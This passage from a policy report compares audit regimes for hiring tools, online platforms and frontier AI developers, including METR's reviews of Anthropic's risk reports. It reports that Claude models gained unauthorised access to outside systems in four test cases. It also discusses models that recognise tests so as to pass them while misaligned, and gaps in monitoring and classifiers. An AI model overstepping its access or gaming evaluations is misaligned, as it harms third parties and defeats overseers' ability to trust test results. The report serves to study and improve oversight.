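| Positive | The platform complied with every duty the auditor examined |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements |
| Negative | The platform failed to comply with at least one duty |

An auditor who cannot examine something must explain why. Unless the audit opinion is positive, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify not doing so and describe what it will do instead. This reply resembles what the Belfer Center's researchers want from frontier developers. The platform must also publish the audit report and its reply, but may remove confidential information from the public versions.

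A single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with one faulty form could receive the same overall opinion as one that ignores most of its duties. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, but they depend on how the auditor interprets the act. A platform can easily show that it has an archive of advertisements, but it is much harder to judge whether its measures to protect children are "effective". The platform supplies the auditor with the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance, and an auditor who accepts a weak one may reach a positive conclusion about a weak measure.

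The European Commission, which enforces these duties, conducts its own investigations. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the platforms released their first audit reports late that year. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with blue "verified" check marks that anyone could buy, keeping a poor archive of advertisements, and hindering researchers who wanted public data. It had preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get such data.

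The case against X shows that the Commission could identify serious problems without a published audit. The audits were not necessarily wrong, because an auditor may have found the same faults. A fair comparison would match each auditor's conclusion with the Commission's finding on the same duty over the same period. Even then, the two could disagree without either being careless if the auditor used the platform's benchmark and the Commission read the law more strictly. The comparison would also cover only the duties that the Commission chose to investigate, probably because it already suspected a breach.

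### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, including those that employers use to select applicants. This is a check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. They are closer to the design controls for medical devices than to New York's bias audit.

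For most high-risk uses on the act's list, including hiring, the maker does the assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the requirements, compares the technical documentation with them, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product or its documents, and registers the system in an EU database. The hiring tool's vendor would in effect conduct an internal audit, and an employer who saw the CE mark might wrongly assume that an outsider had tested the tool.

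Outside bodies have a larger role in two areas. Makers of certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessment unless they follow recognised European standards in full. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment those laws require, which often involves an outside body.

The vendor has less freedom than a New York employer to decide that the rules do not apply. The act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. A tool that scores applicants normally profiles them, so it is not exempt, whether or not the recruiter gives the score more weight than an interview.

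However, the act sets no minimum impact ratio. It requires the vendor to examine its data for possible biases and take suitable measures against them, but lets the vendor choose the fairness test. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a vendor might decide that a routine update of its language model is not substantial. The tool could then go without a new fairness test, although the vendor would still have to monitor its performance.

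Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for hiring tools and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Even on the original timetable, the duties for hiring tools would be only four months old, so there is no body of results to compare with New York's.

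### Which design choices explain the results?

The table compares the three laws. The last column concerns hiring tools and describes the AI Act's full requirements, whatever date they begin.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rules apply | The employer | The Commission, based on user numbers | The vendor, based on a list of uses |
| What counts as failing | No result does | A breach of any duty the auditor examines | A breach of the requirements, with no set fairness threshold |
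| Who checks | An auditor whom the employer or vendor chooses | An auditor whom the platform chooses | The vendor |
| What the checker can see | Whatever the employer and vendor provide | Relevant data and premises, by right | Everything the vendor has |
| What the public can see | A summary on each employer's website | A report without its confidential parts | An entry in a database |
| Who enforces the rules | The city, mainly after complaints | The Commission | National authorities |
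| Highest fine | $1,500 a day for each violation | 6% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |

In New York, the rule on scope probably did the most damage because it let employers exempt themselves without telling anyone. As a result, neither the city nor researchers know how many audits there should be. Nearly all the employers that answered Wright and colleagues said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer claims to use it. The EU can at least list the platforms that must submit an audit, so outsiders can notice if an audit is missing.

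Publication is less useful because the law sets no pass mark. An employer with a bad result does not have to fix the tool, and it can avoid embarrassment and legal risk by hiding the audit. A minimum ratio would give the result a consequence, but it would also give employers another reason to choose favourable data or declare themselves exempt. It would therefore need a clearer scope and better checks. Illinois has taken a different approach. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), since January 2026 the state's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use. Employers there face legal risk for discriminating, rather than for publishing evidence of it.

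Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every version in one public place. This would be an inexpensive way to improve enforcement. The city would not have to search hundreds of websites, employers could not quietly replace an old report, and an employer that used a covered tool without a registered audit would clearly be breaking the law. A registry would not reveal unregistered tools, so the DCWP would still need to inspect some employers that claim to be exempt.

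Audits would improve if auditors had better access to vendors' records and the rules on test data were stricter. An auditor with a right to those records could report results for each employer and type of job, and would have less excuse to use invented applicants. If the city widened the scope of Local Law 144 but kept its current rules on test data, employers could comply by publishing many more audits based on random numbers.

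## How are frontier AI developers being audited?

No American law yet requires outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois will require them from 2028, and six companies have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. For now, outsiders see only what each company agrees to show them. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

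### Why audit the company as well as the model?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits in which independent experts would verify a frontier developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. The experts would have deep access to the company's private information. Some co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, which could gain business if companies adopted the proposal.

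The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack planned with a model's help;
- unintended behaviour, from ordinary errors to a model that pursues the wrong goal;
- poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or users' data;
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

Suppose an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot for three weeks and finds that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. The finding could be correct but give a false impression of the company. The developer's engineers may be using a more capable model internally, with fewer safeguards. A month later, somebody may connect the chatbot to a new tool or loosen one of its filters. A customer may build the model into an agent that splits an attack into steps that each look harmless. The company may protect its public website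 but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole. To avoid them, auditors would examine the developer's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware records could reveal a large undisclosed training run. If the company cannot account for all its computing power, it may be hiding something or may not fully understand its own activities. An auditor who understands the company's governance can better judge how far to trust a document, because they know who wrote it and what the writers stood to gain.

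These parts change at different speeds, so auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the model's public behaviour continuously. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The table gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026. They describe the costs as very uncertain, and for the dates of the two highest levels they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

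| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | Time and cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the parts examined are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Some internals of the main systems, samples of training records, full safety cases and interviews with staff | Several months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
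| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Every model in full, and the authority to examine anything | Several years, several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

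An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might also report that she repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could use computing records to confirm that the company had not hidden a large training run. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company or government determined to cheat, and could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

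The largest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find carelessness but would often miss deliberate deception. A developer that behaved as Volkswagen did could pass an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues still recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because AAL-3 and above were not yet feasible.

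The proposal requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor only at AAL-3 and above. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this requirement should start at a lower level. The proposal includes other safeguards at AAL-2, such as waiting periods before people move between a developer and its auditor. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

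One of the fullest public records of an outside check on a frontier developer concerns METR's review of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. It takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and were produced without their involvement.

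Those reports evaluate what models can do. In February and March 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR separately reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews are closer to audits because METR checks whether the evidence supports a stated claim. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which would improve the company's argument but not necessarily make its models safer.

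Anthropic published its next risk report in August. The 186-page report raises the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. The main ones are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. Anthropic also lists reasons why it could be wrong, for example that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment, and this review would get the lowest grade for control of the auditor on Ghanem and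 Al-Bander's scale.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material withheld from the public, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reason becomes weaker as models improve. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 0.1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 =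 0.005%. If a later model has a 20% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1%, even if the chances of misalignment and safeguard failure stay the same.

The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

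The risk may have been low even if these criticisms are correct. But a good test result is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have done worse. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of misalignment. An aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, while a misaligned one recognises the test and passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is still about 9.5%. If a misaligned model passed only 10% of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to about 1.2%. More tests of the weaker kind would add little, particularly if a model that recognises one test tends to recognise them all.

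Anthropic commented on the draft, and the reviewers made minor changes that did not alter any conclusion. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, and did neither. It deserves credit for allowing an unfavourable review to be published, but the veto still weakens the arrangement, because readers would probably never have learned of a blocked review.

The exercise does not fit neatly into the four assurance levels. The reviewers ran no tests, though even an AAL-1 audit would include them. But they read a confidential risk argument of the kind Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to see at AAL-2.

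### Closer access, more redactions

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they also received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The researchers behind the October review had started work under the older terms and did not have this access.

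The next results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A disagreement about a threshold is more useful than one about whether a risk is "low", because a threshold is a stated criterion to which a company can be held.

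A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that closer access can come with limits on what auditors may publish. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings, and it published a table of the evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss.

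Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. However, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts cannot check whether they would have interpreted it the same way. METR saw far more in November than it had in October, when Anthropic redacted nothing, but the public now has to take more of METR's judgement on trust.

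Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic might have found it anyway, but assembling the transcripts made staff look again at which records existed.

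Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

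The point about authority is stronger than the one about friendships. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic cannot have welcomed, which is some evidence that friendships have not silenced it. But its good record does not oblige Anthropic to let it return after a damaging report, or other developers to admit it at all.

### What the states require

California and New York rely on disclosure, under rules outlined in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news service The Paypers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

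New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. The publicity would matter more to the largest developers than the fine.

These duties give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, but do not show whether its staff follow the published framework. Someone has to see the company's records and interview its staff to find that out.

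Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law resembles the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The value of those audits will depend on their criteria. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a developer can make the audit easier by promising less. It could fail for a small departure from a precise threshold when a vague one would have let it pass. This is a danger because all the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored fell far short of their benchmark. The law will be more useful if auditors can also report that a framework is too weak to test.

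The delay until 2028 gives companies time to organise their records and auditors time to hire people. It also leaves about a year and a half between the law's signing and the first year of compulsory audits. Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk changed between its two 2026 risk reports, which were only about six months apart.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

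*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks, which closely resemble those that large companies use for their accounts. The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the White House agreed with the companies and published on 3 December.

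| Layer | Commitment | Counterpart in finance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Internal controls over accounts | A plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Internal audit | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Outside audit firm | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
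| Board committee | Receive the other layers' reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Audit committee | A first meeting to review compliance, if possible by 31 January 2027 |

Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place, so the auditor may at first have nothing definite to audit against. Hiring the auditor early could still help, because the auditor can point out when a proposed standard is too vague to test. But auditors who help to write the standards will find it harder to criticise them later.

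The published deadlines do not name any auditors, and each company chooses its own. Anthropic could perhaps count METR as its auditor, since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". However, METR's published work concerns particular risks, while the accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work. A traditional audit firm would know how to check controls but might not know how to test a model that recognises when it is being tested.

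The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also said that he would appoint someone to oversee it and a committee of about ten people to monitor the whole effort, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later agreed on the deadlines with the companies. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, though they may face embarrassment.

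### What supporters and critics disagree about

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, particularly after AI companies disclosed hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

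Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The accord may change little at Anthropic, which had outside reviewers before it signed, but it could change more at a company with no similar arrangement. A common deadline also makes it easier to notice who has not hired an auditor, which nobody could do under New York City's hiring law.

The most practical criticism, made by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but her objection is sound. Two developers could meet the same commitment, one by giving a specialist team months of access and the other by paying a firm to review a few of the controls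 it had helped design.

Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose conflicts of interest and have their work independently checked. She also wants them to be free to report a serious fault even when the developer disputes it. These measures would help readers compare reports, but the developer would still choose and pay the assessor, as HireVue did.

Finding qualified auditors will probably be harder than paying for them. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, auditing each of the six signatories once would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million in total at AAL-1, and $6 million or more at AAL-2. These are small sums for companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. But an audit team needs to understand how models behave, how to secure computer systems and how organisations make decisions. Few organisations have all these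 skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists from other organisations.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that even a well-qualified team would know what to measure. She thinks third parties could be valuable, but that the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

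Cotra's argument applies less to some parts of an audit than to others. An auditor can already check whether a safety filter was switched on, who approved a release and whether staff investigated an incident. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the August risk report that a classifier, a program meant to catch dangerous requests, had left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological weapons for eleven months before the company noticed. An auditor can find such a gap without a theory of misalignment, by checking whether a control covers everything it is supposed to. For the risk that a model has hidden aims, Cotra's objection is much harder to answer, and METR's October review supports it.

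She also argues that experts cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. Anthropic's redactions in November, however well justified, therefore have a drawback beyond that one assessment, because researchers at other organisations cannot learn from the evidence or improve the methods.

### From voluntary audits to law

Supporters see the accord as a possible basis for legislation, and its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Companies that have already hired auditors and set up board committees would have less reason to call such a law unworkable, and legislators could see which arrangements had produced useful findings. But companies can also point to a voluntary scheme as proof that no law is needed, and the administration has said it prefers cooperation to regulation.

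A federal law could also replace stricter state rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act. He considers the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin, another critic, objected that it seemed to set an extremely high bar for the government to block the development or release of an AI system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but defended the company's overall record, including its support for California's SB 53.

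A federal law could keep the Illinois audit requirement, replace it with something at least as strong, or cancel it before the first compulsory audit in 2028. A national audit requirement would have the advantage of holding every large American developer to the same rules. But if the federal law required only published frameworks and incident reports, companies would again decide for themselves whether to let an auditor in.
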